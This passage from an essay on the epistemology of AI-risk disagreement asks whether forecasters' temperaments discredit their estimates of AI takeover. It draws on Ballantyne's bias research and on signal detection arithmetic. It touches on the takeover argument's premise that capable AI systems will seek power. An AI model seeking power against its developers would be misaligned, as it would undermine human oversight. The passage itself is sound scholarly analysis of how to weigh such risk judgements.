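People on both sides have dispositions and interests that could explain their views. If anxiety discredits those who warn of catastrophe, then a taste for risk, a trusting nature or a wish for eternal life discredits those who offer reassurance. Either side may also have a financial interest, such as sales of a book about AI risk or shares in AI companies. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, warns that an accusation of bias will "explode in our hands" if the same factor applies to the accuser.

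A simple calculation shows the consequence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, the worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%. An observer who gave the two groups equal weight would arrive at an average of about 10%. If she then decided that temperament made both groups half as trustworthy, she would halve both weights, and the average would stay the same:

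(0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12%)/(0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 10%

She should be less confident in the average and rely more on her other evidence, but she has no reason to move towards either group. Halving only the worried group's weight would lower the average to about 7%, and halving only the sceptics' weight would raise it to about 13%. She would need evidence that one side's disposition is less reliable than the other's to justify either change.

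Researchers could gather such evidence by measuring people's dispositions, asking them for thousands of forecasts about events in the next year or two, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. If anxious people gave 30% to events that happened 10% of the time, while calm people's estimates were about right, that would break the symmetry in favour of the calm people. The sceptics in the debate already have an advantage of this kind, since most of them were superforecasters. But they earned their record on questions that were resolved soon enough to be scored, and it isn't clear how well that record predicts their accuracy about extinction by 2100.

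### Judging one's own bias

Ballantyne explains why it is unsafe to break the symmetry by appealing to one's own objectivity, as many people would try to do. Psychologists have found that people see bias much more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. People judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which does not reveal most biases. A biased judgement feels just like an unbiased one, and remembering how hard one tried to be fair makes it seem even better.

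People also tend to assume that they see the world as it is, so they expect other well-informed people to agree with them and suspect bias in those who don't. In one experiment that Ballantyne cites, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it more to self-interest than students who supported it did. Two AI researchers who disagree about takeover are likely to suspect each other of bias in the same way, one seeing paranoia and the other complacency.

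Ballantyne allows that accusations of bias can be reasonable. If a man at a school music contest insists that Aksel played best and turns out to be Aksel's father, other listeners can discount his opinion without assuming that he is wrong about the music, because they have independent reason to think that parents are partial. But if he is also a professional judge whose training helps him avoid favouring his own students, they should discount it less. Someone who blames a researcher's worry on anxiety should therefore check whether anything offsets the anxiety, such as years of practice at forecasting. Ballantyne suspects that people rarely look for such factors in their opponents.

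Learning about one's own disposition provides what philosophers call higher-order evidence, or evidence about how well one has handled the other evidence. Ballantyne's example is a pilot above 10,000 feet who has calculated how much fuel she has left. She knows that lack of oxygen at that height often impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. She should therefore trust her calculation less, even though she has learned nothing more about the fuel. Repeating the calculation won't help if her brain is short of oxygen, so she needs an independent check, such as an oxygen detector.

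A researcher who learns that she is unusually anxious has less reason than the pilot to doubt her own judgement. The effects of thin air are well established. In early experiments, scientists sat in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. They felt perfectly sane, but their notes were illegible until someone let the air back in. Nobody has comparable evidence that anxiety, right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) or social dominance orientation (SDO) makes people's judgements about AI worse, or by how much. She has reason to look for a way to check whether anxiety is distorting her judgement, but not yet to discard her conclusion.

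### Temperament as a way of noticing evidence

William James thought that temperament could influence philosophy legitimately as well as distort it. Williams defends this view against three objections in *The Role of Temperament in Philosophical Inquiry*. Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse object that it turns disagreements about the world into mere differences of psychology, which no argument can settle. Cheryl Misak objects that a theory's truth does not depend on whether anyone finds it satisfying. Gerald Myers objects that our feelings could guide us to reality only if the two were somehow in harmony from the start.

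Williams replies that temperament isn't evidence for a theory, but it can make people sensitive to evidence. A person with a passionate interest in an idea, and an equally strong fear of being wrong about it, will notice facts that an indifferent person would miss. People still have to use experience and argument to decide whether the idea is true. In Williams's interpretation of James, temperament may also help people choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well, because a philosophy has to be something they can live by. This second role doesn't apply to AI forecasts, since nobody should choose a probability because it is easier to live with.

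How far people should trust this sensitivity depends on how they acquired it. Williams borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Hookway, in which an experienced mountain walker feels anxious on a particular slope and is right to take the feeling seriously, because years of walking have trained it. A researcher's unease about an AI system may be similarly well trained if it concerns kinds of failure she has seen in other systems, but no one has had the experience needed to train their unease about human extinction.

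Unlike the psychologist in Quillette, the pragmatist philosopher Charles Peirce used evolution as a reason to trust instinct. He argued that people guess right more often than chance would predict because the human mind developed under the influence of the world it tries to understand. Both arguments depend on whether AI resembles the things that shaped our instincts, and we can't determine that from evolutionary theory alone.

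### What such explanations are good for

Knowing people's dispositions can help a listener interpret what they say. In the signal detection example, an alarm from the calm assessor is better evidence of a threat, because 26% of his alarms are real, compared with 16% of the alert assessor's. Reassurance from the alert assessor is better evidence of safety, because only 3% of the threats she dismisses are real, compared with 6% for the calm assessor. A warning from someone who rarely worries, or an all-clear from someone who nearly always does, therefore deserves extra attention.

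The same information gives people a reason to recheck their own judgement. They can argue against their first conclusion, but Ballantyne notes that this can backfire, since people who struggle to find opposing arguments may become more certain they were right. Asking someone else for the opposing arguments may work better. Ballantyne also suggests learning from the practice of recusal, in which a journal editor with a possible bias lets someone else decide. A laboratory could similarly ask people with no stake in a system's release to judge its safety tests.

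Judges with varied temperaments may also do better together than judges who are all alike. Suppose that two assessors, each with a d′ of 1, average their impressions of the evidence before deciding, and that their errors have a correlation *r*. Together they have:

d′ = √[2/(1 + *r*)]

Two assessors who each have a d′ (a measure of how well they distinguish real threats from false ones) of 1 can do better by combining their judgments. If they have similar temperaments and tend to make the same mistakes (*r* = 0.5), their joint d′ is about 1.15. If their temperaments differ and their mistakes are unrelated, it is about 1.41. With the threshold set to allow 16% false alarms, one assessor alone catches 50% of real threats, the similar pair 56% and the varied pair 66%. The varied pair's advantage depends on differences in temperament leading to different mistakes, which nobody has shown for AI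 risk. The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey, few of whom were conservative or traditional, would be a natural group in which to test this.

An explanation is most useful when it identifies the premise a disposition affects. Suppose a researcher with a strong competitive-world belief accepts the takeover argument. Her disposition is a reason to recheck the premise that capable AI systems will seek power, which she may have accepted too easily because she expects the same of people. She could compare it with what AI agents do in tests, or ask a more trusting colleague to look for flaws. Her disposition gives her much less reason to doubt the premise that developers don't yet know how to give AI systems the goals they intend. A trusting researcher who rejects the argument should recheck his confidence that developers will notice dangerous behaviour and fix it in time.
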